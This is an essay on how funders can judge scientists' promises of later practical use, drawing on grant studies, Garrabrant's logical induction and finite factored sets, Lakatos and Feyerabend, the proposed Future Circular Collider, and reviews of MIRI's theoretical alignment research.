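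In a 2019 study of young applicants to the US National Institutes of Health, Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found that those who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to drop out of the agency's funding system than those who narrowly won one. But those who missed and stayed later did better than the narrow winners. So an early failure is weak evidence against someone who is still in the field, especially if it was a near miss.

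*Science Utopia?* (2026) ran the comparison in a simulation, with language models playing 500 scientists in each of three artificial research communities. Narrow winners gained no detectable advantage in later funding. The estimated effect was −1.5 units of resources, with a 95% interval from −14.5 to +11.5, so the simulation doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Every simulated applicant near the cutoff applied again. Real applicants sometimes give up, which partly explained the gap in the Netherlands, so the simulation is weak evidence against a Matthew effect among real scientists.

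A record also leaves out information that the proposal contains. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health had funded between 1980 and 2008. A reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The relationship held after they controlled for the applicants' publications, earlier grants and institutions, which suggests that reviewers can learn something from a proposal that they couldn't learn from the applicant's history.

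Li and Agha had no results for rejected proposals, and the scores may be too coarse for close decisions. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the best-scoring grants in the same data and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing the most productive ones.

### Two results by the same mathematician

A record in pure theory is harder to interpret, because the earlier success may not have been a practical one. Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician who works on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a talk transcribed as *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), he told listeners who already knew his work that by his "personal aesthetics" the subject was "about as exciting as Logical Induction". The remark expressed his enthusiasm and did not prove the subject useful, but a listener who admired Logical Induction could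 reasonably take it as a reason to study the new work.

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It uses a kind of market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement each day. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

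Suppose the market keeps charging 0.30 for shares in statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", although about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells one share in each of many such statements receives 0.30 per share and pays out an average of 0.10, so her profits grow without limit. A market that meets the condition must eventually correct its prices. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can, in principle, run such a market.

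Garrabrant's finite factored sets concern time and cause. Judea Pearl's method represents variables as points joined by arrows, and uses statistics to work out which way some of the arrows point. If there are only two variables and they are correlated, Pearl's method can't find the direction, but Garrabrant's sometimes can.

Imagine a telegraph operator who sends a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0 in the rest, over a line that flips one digit in five at random. An analyst gets the sent and received digits in two unlabelled columns. The columns disagree in 20% of cases whether the operator sent a 1 or a 0, but they disagree in 14% of cases where a 1 arrived and 27% of cases where a 0 arrived. So whether the digits match is independent of the sent digit but not of the received digit. In Garrabrant's framework, it follows that the sent column comes first.

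The framework begins with a finite set of possibilities and a list of questions, called factors. Every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility, as a row and a column pick out a square on a chessboard. Here the factors are "what did she send?" and "did the line flip it?". The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The sent digit's history contains only the first factor, while the received digit's history contains both. One variable comes before another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's history.

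Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) proved that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of probabilities for the factors. He also proved a version for variables that become independent once something else is known. These results let an analyst reason from statistics to histories, and from histories to an order in time.

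Garrabrant's motivation was that reasoning about agents tends to be circular. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he and the host discuss a player of the board game Go whose prediction of what will happen affects her move, which affects what happens. Garrabrant proposes treating the prediction as a less detailed version of the outcome. In his framework, a less detailed version never comes later than the full one, so this might remove some of the circularity.

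### What readers doubted

Some readers had trouble seeing what the new mathematics was for. One commenter on the talk, cousin_it, imagined that Bob looks inside ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them. By Garrabrant's definition, Alice's knowledge comes before Bob's, even though she got it from him. cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from such a "before". Garrabrant replied, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," and then listed some possible conclusions, such as which facts somebody is likely to learn first.

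The same commenter noticed that the telegraph method can go wrong if both columns are half 1s and half 0s. For example, if the columns record whether people are taller than the median and whether they are older than the median, the test would put each before the other. Garrabrant answered that the method excludes such special probabilities, as Pearl's does, and that he had ideas for extending it to them.

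Another reader understood the mathematics but not the reason for switching to it. Garrabrant's main reason was that the framework keeps many advantages of Pearl's and also lets one variable be a rough version of another. A third reader, habryka, wrote in a later review that he had thought about factored sets a good deal but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, which he attributed partly to his own dislike of combinatorics, Garrabrant's field. But Ben Pace, who recommended the post to the site's readers, thought it made substantial improvements on Pearl's approach.

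Garrabrant told AXRP that he had "opinions in both directions about the usefulness" of this research, and that he still sometimes pictured Pearl's graphs when he worked on factored sets. He considered this a bad sign, but only a weak one because the framework was so new. He put his fullest list of applications in a later post, which he described as much more speculative than the rest, and warned that some of the applications would very likely be dead ends.

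### What people have built since

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), the main sequel to finite factored sets, shows that Pearl's graphs generally fail to represent all the independences when some variables are exact functions of others. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a function of the energies of its particles. The paper's models handle such cases, and it proves a more general version of a central theorem about Pearl's graphs. Garrabrant and colleagues mention their interest in applying the models to interpretability but don't develop this use.

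Logical induction has had more time. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) places it in a line of research that uses markets to model reasoners with limited computing power. The Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, a later model in that line, lets traders bid for the right to make each decision. Levine suggests that logical induction could help AI systems cooperate. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to act before it can prove what the program will do, and a logical inductor would give it a probability that the program will cooperate.

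Two research agendas from 2026 also start from logical induction. The first treats an agent's actions as beliefs that come true because the agent holds them, and its author hopes to derive a new game theory from this. The second, by the same author, concerns whether an agent's preferences could come from the order in which its market considers traders. The author concedes that the original algorithm is hopelessly slow and that nobody knows a good way to approximate it. Part of the trouble is that the condition on traders is so strict. For example, the market must eventually price the nth digit of π correctly by day n, even though the digits follow no known pattern that would make this easy.

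Other researchers have found logical induction worth building on, which is a success by the standards of theory. But their work consists of further theories and proposals, not applications. Levine's suggestion would become an application if somebody built it into working agents.

### Is good mathematics a sign of later use?

To judge a promise of usefulness, the funder has to separate the chance that Garrabrant produces a good theory from the chance that a good theory of this kind proves useful. Suppose an unknown mathematician has a 20% chance of producing a good theory, a mathematician with Garrabrant's record has a 60% chance, and 5% of good theories of this kind prove useful. The record then triples the chance of a useful result, from 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% to 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%. Even a mathematician who was certain to produce a good theory would have only a 5% chance of producing a useful one.

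To justify an estimate above 5%, he would need a record of choosing theories that people later use. Logical induction isn't yet evidence of such a record, but it also gives a critic little evidence against him. If the funder counted its lack of applications after ten years as one failure, the Beta calculation would lower a 5% estimate to 4.8% or 3.3%, depending on how much researchers differ. If ten years is too early to judge, the estimate shouldn't change.

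Someone could reply that mathematical taste and practical usefulness go together, because a concept that simplifies many problems will probably simplify practical ones too. Garrabrant gives some support for this. He told AXRP that when he tried to think about more practical safety questions, he kept running into the same confusions about time and about where an agent ends and its environment begins. He also thought his work on these problems had accidentally led him to a possible way of telling which concepts are basic. For example, an observer can describe a coloured digit by its number and colour, or by its number and "grue", an invented property shared only by green 0s and blue 1s. His method could, in principle, show that colour is the more basic concept, which might help people work out what concepts a neural network uses.

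This is a reason to investigate the connection, and a funder might raise the 5% somewhat because of it. But it is Garrabrant's own account of what his work might do, so it can't serve as a record of use. The outside evidence concerns the mathematics. For example, he counted the ways to factor a set of each size and found that the resulting sequence was missing from an online encyclopedia of about 300,000 number sequences. That is a good independent check that the idea was new, but it doesn't show that the idea is useful. Funders that reviewed MIRI's research also had to decide how much expert praise for its theorems should count towards its practical aims.

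### Borrowing a record from other theories

A theory can have a track record too, such as how fast it has been solving problems, which is Laudan's criterion. The philosopher Richard Dawid argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that a theory with no successful tests can be supported by the record of similar theories. If physicists trusted earlier theories in the same research programme before anyone could test them, and those theories later passed their tests, a new theory that physicists trust for the same reasons deserves more credence. He calls this the meta-inductive argument.

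Dawid's main examples come from the standard model of particle physics. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and many were confident it existed long before experiments found it in 2012. Dawid wants to extend some of that confidence to string theory, which nobody has been able to test directly. He combines this argument with two others: physicists have searched hard for alternatives to string theory without finding any, and the theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

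This argument has the same form as the director's, with theories in place of projects, so it also depends on a full list of attempts. The obvious objection is that someone who already knows which theories succeeded can choose a comparison class that gives the answer they want. Suppose a physicist lists four theories that convinced her colleagues before testing, and all four passed. If she began by treating all success rates as equally likely (a Beta distribution with a = b = 1), her estimate for the next theory is 5/6, or 83%. If a critic then adds six theories that seemed just as convincing but failed, the estimate drops to 5/12, or 42%.

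One such failure is an elegant theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to unify three of the four fundamental forces. It predicted that protons decay, and experiments in the 1980s ruled out the simplest version because protons did not decay at the predicted rate. Defenders of Dawid could reply that this theory doesn't belong in the class, perhaps because it had too many rivals. That reply is fair if they would have excluded the theory before they knew the result, but any class can have a perfect record if they tighten its definition after each failure.

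Dawid's argument also concerns whether a theory is likely to be right, so even if it works for string theory, it gives no reason to expect an application.

People who promise applications often borrow records in the same way. Those who hope agent foundations will produce something like Newton's *Principia* or the Church–Turing thesis are comparing it with two of the most successful theories in history, whose success is already known. A fair comparison would start with a rule, such as "mathematical theories whose supporters expected them to explain many other fields", applied by someone who hadn't looked at the results. The list would have to include catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes sudden changes. In the 1970s its enthusiasts applied it to subjects ranging from embryos to prison riots, and before the decade ended critics were calling many of those applications unfounded.

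## When has a promise been postponed too long?

Suppose the funder backed the director, who had said that in the third year her laboratory would mix its protein with a measles vaccine. It is now the ninth year and no such vaccine exists. She explains that the protein clumped, and that a modified version then worked in water but not in the vaccine. She says the group needs five more years to find out why. All of this could be true, and good programmes also run late, so the funder has to judge whether this one is merely slow.

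### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed the best-known way of telling a healthy research programme from a failing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out his account, in which a programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members refuse to give up and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Newton's followers, for example, kept the law of gravitation, and if a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another body pulling on it.

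Lakatos accepted this stubbornness, since he thought every theory has known failures from the start. He judged a programme by what its adjustments lead to. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and its rivals do not, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their predictions keep failing.

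Newton's theory let Edmond Halley predict when and where a comet would return, and it returned as predicted. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, Marxists explained the failures, but in Lakatos's view they never successfully predicted a surprising fact.

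Progress in this sense partly depends on resources. Lakatos conceded in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that brilliant scholars with a rich society behind them might push "any fantastic programme ahead". This is awkward for a funder, because its own money may have bought the progress it now takes as a reason to pay for more.

### Why not wait a little longer?

Feyerabend agreed that scientists can reasonably stick to a theory in trouble. In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), he pointed out that theories improve, that experiments contain errors, and that the other sciences needed for a test may lag behind. For example, physicists took about 25 years to account for the disturbances in Dayton Miller's repetition of a famous experiment on the speed of light.

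Feyerabend pointed out that Lakatos set no limit on how long to wait for a degenerating research programme to recover. Such a programme may be about to recover, so no one can use Lakatos's test to decide when to stop unless it comes with a deadline. Any deadline is open to Feyerabend's objection: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

In 1974, for example, with Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that the programme explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain these gains, and the environmental programme took the lead.

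Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to do. They could stay with a degenerating programme if they publicly admitted that their predictions had failed or that they had made none. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds some cheerful threats to demolish Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters to him, but no developed answer. In a 1971 essay, however, Lakatos suggested that journals should refuse to publish people who persist with a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them.

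Feyerabend was attacking a permanent standard of rationality for all of science, which a funder doesn't need. A funder has to decide only whether next year's money would do more good elsewhere, so it can stop paying for a programme without declaring that the programme has failed.

A funder can also answer the question about waiting with some arithmetic. Let p be the chance, at the start, that the vaccine will ever arrive, and let F be the share of successful projects that would have delivered by now. If nothing has arrived, the remaining chance is

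p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of ever delivering its promised application, and half of the remaining successes arrive each decade. The chance falls to 11% after ten years without success, 6% after twenty and 3% after thirty. The case for funding weakens gradually, with no particular moment at which waiting becomes irrational, and the funder should stop when the remaining chance no longer justifies the cost.

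If the director had said at the outset that only a tenth of successes arrive within ten years, a decade without a vaccine would lower the chance of success only from 20% to 18%. A long timetable therefore helps a promise stay credible despite delays, but it should also make the promise less attractive to a funder who wants the vaccine soon. The director could avoid this drawback by winning the grant with a short timetable and switching to the long one in the ninth year. To prevent this, the funder should write down the expected timetable before it pays.

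### From predictions to uses

Lakatos's test concerns predictions, but a funder can adapt it to promised uses. The core of the director's project is the idea that the protein can protect things other than bacteria, but she may adjust her plan for the vaccine.

When the protein in a candidate vaccine clumps, a researcher might propose adding a sugar and predict that the mixture will then last a week at 40°C. This is a new prediction, and the funder can check it within a month. If the mixture lasts the week, the project has progressed, although there is still no vaccine. If she says only that clumping was harder to solve than anyone expected, she has explained a failure without predicting anything. Every researcher has to do that occasionally, but a project in which it happens five times in a row is degenerating.

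Lakatos gave no credit for predictions that a rival programme also makes. Similarly, a vaccine that lasts a week in the heat is no practical progress if another manufacturer already sells one that lasts a month.

A programme can pass the test for its predictions but fail it for its promised uses, so researchers can't answer a funder's question about a promised vaccine by listing excellent papers on the bacterium.

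A programme can also drift away from its original problem. Lakatos's example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. Carnap solved some of them, so the work looked busy and successful, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. In the worst cases, people work only on problems they created while trying to solve the original one. The laboratory would be close to that if it spent its ninth year studying why the modified protein reacts with the chemical it had added to stop the first protein from clumping.

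### A quiet period in particle physics

In 2012 physicists discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They have since searched for particles outside the Standard Model, the current theory of matter, and found nothing conclusive. CERN has studied a successor, the Future Circular Collider, which would need a new tunnel about 91 km around. It would first collide electrons with positrons and later collide protons at energies of up to 100 TeV, about seven times the present machine's maximum.

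Because Laudan's rate of progress depends on the period chosen, critics can point to the years since 2012 and supporters can point to the twentieth century. The table shows the number of discoveries, up to October 2026, of particles that are fundamental in the Standard Model.

| Counting from the start of | New fundamental particles | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9 | one every 6 years |
| 1990 | 3 | one every 12 years |
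| 2001 | 1 | one in 26 years |
| 2013 | 0 | none in 14 years |

If discoveries of elementary particles had continued at random at their average rate from 1970 to 2012, the chance of 14 years without one would be only about 5%. At the average rate from 1990 to 2012, the chance would be about 16%, so it isn't clear that the field has slowed down. The result also depends on which discoveries are counted, since the present collider has found dozens of new composite particles, which are made of known ones.

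None of these rates shows what a more powerful machine would find. Fischer argues that physicists have to explain their weak recent record, but that it isn't enough reason to reject a new collider, because nobody knows whether the trend will continue at higher energies. Gravitational-wave astronomy lends this argument some support. The first LIGO detectors searched for ripples in space from colliding stars and black holes from 2002 to 2010 and found none. The upgraded detectors found one in 2015.

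An empty search can raise or lower the chance of success in the next place. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her keys are in the kitchen, a 20% chance that they are in the hall and a 30% chance that she dropped them outside. If she searches the kitchen thoroughly and finds nothing, the chance that they are in the hall rises to 40%. Now suppose an angler thinks there is a 50% chance that a lake contains fish, and that if it does, he has a 90% chance of catching one in a day at either end. Before he starts, his chance of a catch at the far end is 45%. After a day at the near end without a catch, it falls to about 8%, because the lake probably has no fish.

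Physicists who relied on the naturalness principle are more like the angler. The principle implied that new particles should exist at energies not far above the Higgs boson's, because otherwise the Standard Model's parameters would have to be very finely tuned. The particles haven't appeared, and many physicists now doubt the principle, so they have less reason to expect anything just beyond the energies they have searched. Others reason more like the woman with the keys. They know the Standard Model is incomplete, because it leaves out gravity, but the missing physics may appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any machine people can build.

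Supporters of the new collider also appeal to the record of earlier ones. As Fischer (2025) explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, past success gives some inductive support, and it leaves the community with people who know how to build and manage such machines. CERN has also reused a tunnel before, building the Large Hadron Collider in one that had housed an earlier collider. The argument works only if the new project resembles the old ones, and opponents say that it doesn't. The Large Hadron Collider had a definite question to settle, and many physicists thought that ruling out the Higgs boson would have taught them at least as much as finding it.

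The philosopher Michela Massimi answers that particle physicists also explore, and that they learn something when they rule out possibilities. Fischer agrees, but doesn't conclude that CERN should build the collider. The plan covers about 70 years, including roughly 20 to prepare and build the first machine. It would tie up enormous resources while new questions arise that another machine might answer better.

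So neither the quiet period nor the successful century settles the matter. The stronger arguments for the collider are about what it would measure even if there are no new particles, such as the detailed properties of the Higgs boson. Funders can hold physicists to promises to make such measurements. In 2023 Roser and colleagues compared 25 proposed colliders by energy, collision rate, cost and technical risk, without first deciding which question each should answer. Supporters of a collider have broken a promise if it misses its planned energy, but if it reaches that energy and finds no new particle, they have broken one only if they promised a particle.

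### What a promise does before it comes true

Naturalness also gave physicists hope that discoveries were close. Sociologists of expectations study effects like this. Harro van Lente began studying such effects in new technologies in the 1990s, and in 2006 he, Mads Borup and two colleagues published an overview of the field.

In their account, a promise attracts money, staff and allies long before anyone knows whether it will come true. Once enough people accept it, they treat it as a requirement that researchers have to meet. Competitors then have to make similar promises or explain why they can't. Chipmakers, for example, planned for the steady doubling known as Moore's law partly because they expected their rivals to keep up with it.

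The people who make a promise often don't suffer when it fails. By the time it is supposed to be fulfilled, they may have changed jobs or retired, or the funder may be more interested in a newer promise. A physicist who is 35 when the preparations for CERN's plan begin would be 105 when it ends. Even if she is honest, this gives her less reason to be careful. The disappointment may instead damage the reputation of the whole field, including people who promised nothing.

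This shows that researchers have reasons to promise too much, but not that their promises are false. Some promises even become true because people believed them and paid for the work. It is also hard to say what would make a promise false. The scientists behind the 101 highly promising technologies in the 2003 study didn't claim that every one would reach patients. If they privately gave each technology a 5% chance of a licence, their estimates were about right. If they thought the chance was 50%, they were badly overconfident. They published no probabilities, so we can't tell how overconfident they were, if at all.

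Competition can make even honest researchers' probability estimates unreliable. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of success, and the funder pays whichever sounds most confident. A laboratory that says 5% loses to one that says 30%. In the next round everyone says 30%, and the estimates no longer help the funder choose. If the funder then divides every estimate by six to correct for the exaggeration, it treats any laboratory that still says 5% as having less than a 1% chance. Asking for probabilities therefore helps only if the funder also records the answers and later checks them against the results.

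### Four signs, and good programmes that lack them

The most useful sign a funder can look for is a series of dated intermediate results, such as a mixture that survives a week in the heat by next June, because results are harder to fake than confidence. Tasks chosen to stand in for a distant goal do raise problems of their own. Andrew Wiles would have failed this test, since he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before announcing a proof in 1993, and then needed another year to repair it. But his university was risking only one salary. A funder can waive the requirement for a cheap project and still insist on it for a laboratory of thirty people. It should also check that the promised results are worth having, since a group can easily promise what it has already done.

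It is also a good sign if researchers say in advance what would make them give up. The director might agree to stop if no version of the protein works with the vaccine by the end of the fourth year. But Newton's followers would have been wrong to promise to abandon gravitation as soon as a planet left its predicted path. Uranus did, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune pulling on it. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury, but nobody found the extra planet, and it took Einstein's theory to explain the orbit. Since nobody could have known beforehand whether an unseen planet or a faulty theory was responsible, a stopping condition should end a grant or a particular route to a use without requiring anyone to give up the idea behind it.

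If a programme is making practical progress, outsiders should begin to use its results, though this can take a long time. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that altering one of the building blocks of messenger RNA made it much less likely to set off an inflammatory reaction. Few people took much notice, but fifteen years later the makers of the first two widely used RNA vaccines against Covid-19 built on the discovery. A funder who finds no outside users should therefore ask whether anyone else has had the means and a reason to use the work. It is a much worse sign if, for example, three vaccine companies have tried a programme's protein and dropped it than if none has been able to try it.

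The last sign is a goal that stays fixed. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin was trying to make quinine, a malaria drug, and instead made a purple dye that helped to start the synthetic dye industry. Lakatos did not object to such changes if the new problem was more important than the old one. The funder can welcome the dye too, but it should record the attempt to make quinine as a failure and treat the dye as a new proposal that must compete with others. Otherwise a programme could avoid ever being recorded as a failure by changing its goal often enough.

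A good programme can lack any of these signs, and occasionally it may lack all four. But its supporters would then have no evidence to distinguish it from an empty programme. The funder should usually refuse to support it, even though it may lose something valuable by refusing.

### What a critic can fairly demand

Refusing to fund work is different from saying that nobody should do it. Alongside DiMarco and Khalifa's obligations to pursue valuable questions, there are prohibitions on pursuing others, which Fischer also discusses. If a question has a serious enough flaw, such as requiring animals to suffer unnecessarily, no scientist should pursue it. These rules can be overridden, for example when the only way to develop an urgently needed vaccine would harm laboratory animals.

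Fischer finds it hard to decide how specific the rules should be. Rules that cover only extreme cases leave most choices open, while very specific rules will conflict, and someone has to decide which one applies. A rule against pursuing any promise that researchers have postponed three times would have this problem. It would stop some empty programmes, but it would also forbid work on an important disease merely because the disease is hard to treat.

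DiMarco and Khalifa's obligations allow a more precise criticism of the director because they apply only to scientists who are able to answer the question. The bacteriologists have found the protein and shown that it works in water. The remaining problem is how to mix it into a vaccine, which is a job for people who formulate vaccines. After nine years, the critic can ask the director to give those people her samples and her full list of failures, and ask the funder to offer them the next grant. The critic can do this without saying that nobody should try to protect vaccines with the protein.

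## How has theoretical alignment research defended its later usefulness?

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked donors to pay for mathematics because it would later make AI systems safer. Its plan for agent foundations, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, argued that researchers could make progress now on foundational problems, and that this would make it easier to build aligned systems later. Many donors and AI researchers couldn't see how the mathematics would help. For example, it isn't obvious how logical induction, which uses a market in mathematical statements, would stop an AI system from doing harm.

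### Cannonballs and the Moon

The best-known reply is "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote in 2018 and the institute published. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but no calculus and no theory of gravity.

Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute. She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon and launched won't arrive. Her institute studies an imaginary cannon on a perfectly round Earth without air, rather than designing rockets. It asks how fast and at what angle a ball would have to leave the cannon to circle the Earth for ever. Alfonso, a sceptic, points out that nobody is going to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon. Beth agrees, and says he is drawing "much too direct of a line" between her mathematics and future rockets.

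Beth's reason is that everyone is still so confused about trajectories that nobody can explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. Anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. She works on idealised cannonballs because questions about them have definite answers. Once her colleagues allow for air and varying acceleration, they can't even prove that a rocket won't fly in a square. Alfonso prefers to put fins on the rocket and steer. When Beth asks him to sketch its path, he says that it goes from the Earth to the Moon, which is too vague to disprove.

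Alfonso also asks Beth what good would come of solving one of her problems. She answers that mainly "we'd be less confused", and that her colleagues might then be able to describe slightly more realistic trajectories. She admits that even the cannonball problem may turn out not to matter.

The dialogue helped some readers. One had assumed that each of MIRI's problems stood for a particular fault MIRI expected in future AI systems and, after reading it, understood that the problems were meant to expose gaps in basic theory. Another reader, who was just learning about MIRI, became less convinced of the value of its research. This reader expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the spaceplane engineers in the story, and couldn't see why the analogy was strong evidence that MIRI was right.

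The bigger problem is that readers know how Beth's story would end. A fast enough cannonball does go into orbit, the "tiny vectors" she adds up lead to calculus, and engineers used both ideas to reach the Moon. The story is therefore built on the assumption that the theory under development is the one engineers will need, which MIRI's critics dispute. A colleague of Beth's who studied the musical harmony of the planets could give Alfonso nearly all the same answers. Engineers also sometimes succeed before theorists do. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824.

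A defender of theoretical alignment research could argue that the builders of steam engines could try again after a boiler burst, whereas people may get only one attempt at a very powerful AI system. This is a good reason to want a theory first, but it isn't evidence that anyone is working on the right theory.

In MIRI's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional researcher named Beth argues that people who want to reach the Moon should first work out how to fire a cannonball into orbit. Her claim could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful. If engineers landed a rocket on the Moon and still couldn't solve the cannonball problem, she would be wrong about its importance. Companies have built very capable AI systems without solving MIRI's problems, but that alone doesn't refute MIRI's claim, which was about making such systems safe.

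### Four promises

MIRI called the main part of this research highly reliable agent design. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the arguments for it from papers, online discussions and conversations with experts. They found four, and the promised benefits differ. Supporters had sometimes used several of these arguments, or hadn't made clear which one they meant.

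The most modest argument is incidental utility. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that decision theory helps people understand how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. If theorists describe the flaw, developers can watch for it. This promise fails if developers never encounter such flaws or would have noticed them anyway. The research could also do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe, which Dai gave as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. Incidental utility is easy to defend because its defenders don't have to claim that the work is better than other safety research, but for the same reason it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

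Beth's argument is based on deconfusion, a term MIRI introduced. People were once confused about infinity and about where animals came from, and later learned to reason clearly about both. Supporters expect similar progress on what an agent is, or on how to reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They think clearer concepts will help developers foresee, detect and fix faults, even if the work produces no exact theory. They also claim that without this clarity there is little hope of aligning advanced AI.

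Aligning a very capable system while remaining just as confused about agency would disprove the claim that deconfusion is necessary. It is harder to show that deconfusion doesn't help, because theorists usually judge their own confusion. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that a technique usable in a safe AI will probably have a simple core that takes about three paragraphs to explain. A funder could give those paragraphs to engineers uninvolved in the research and see whether they find faults that other engineers miss.

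Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that work on machine learning also makes people less confused, so agent foundations may not be the best way to reduce confusion. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on. For example, a rough idea of what shoppers want may be enough to predict one shop's sales, but an economist who derives a theory of trade from it, and then predicts inflation from that theory, will probably be wrong.

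Precise specification is the more ambitious promise that researchers will find a theory of rationality exact enough to let them build an advanced AI system from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Logically, this requires only that there is at least one advanced system people can understand this way. The promise fails if good reasoning is too messy for an exact theory, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw reasons to expect. It also fails if using the theory would take too much computing power, or if companies build advanced AI by other means first. The last seems to be happening, since the most capable systems of 2026 are trained neural networks that nobody derived from a theory of rationality.

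The prediction argument requires a theory that can predict roughly what any agent will do, including advanced systems that engineers have trained without understanding them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who says he is working towards such a theory, compares it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas will behave without calculating the motion of every particle. Rice and Manheim found no researcher at MIRI who made this argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to the institute. It requires more of the theory than the other arguments do, but it is also the easiest to test, because a theory that covers every agent has to work for agents that already exist, and a single clear failure would count against it.

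These differences matter when a promise looks unlikely to be kept. If a critic shows that nobody will build AI from an exact theory, a supporter may answer that the aim was only to reduce confusion. That reply is fair if the supporter stated that aim at the start, but a supporter who had promised a precise specification is changing the goal, and a funder should record the original promise as broken.

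### Open Philanthropy's reviews

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to evaluate MIRI's research in 2016. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. The advisers included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it related to safety.

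The reviewers mostly thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on how a computer system can reason about systems like itself, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have produced. In a rough summary, the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

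The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, companies still use deep learning to build the leading systems, so this scenario looks closer to happening. But some advisers thought that versions of the research could have significant value, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

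MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress, and it deserves credit for recording this before the reviews. If it was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the research. But in that case good progress wouldn't have shown up in the reviews either, so a funder would have needed some other way to check the promise, and Open Philanthropy didn't see a compelling one.

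The funder nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years because of its doubts about the research. Several of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the promised use of the theorems. It wanted to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and to recognise that MIRI had described the problem of giving AI systems the right values before many others took it seriously. It also counted part of the money as compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. But it gave weight to the possibility that its assessment of the research was wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work.

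Open Philanthropy increased its support a year later. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant of $1.25 million a year for three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The first reason it gives is a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since made several other grants in the same area. It remained sceptical of the research, but thought there was now a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

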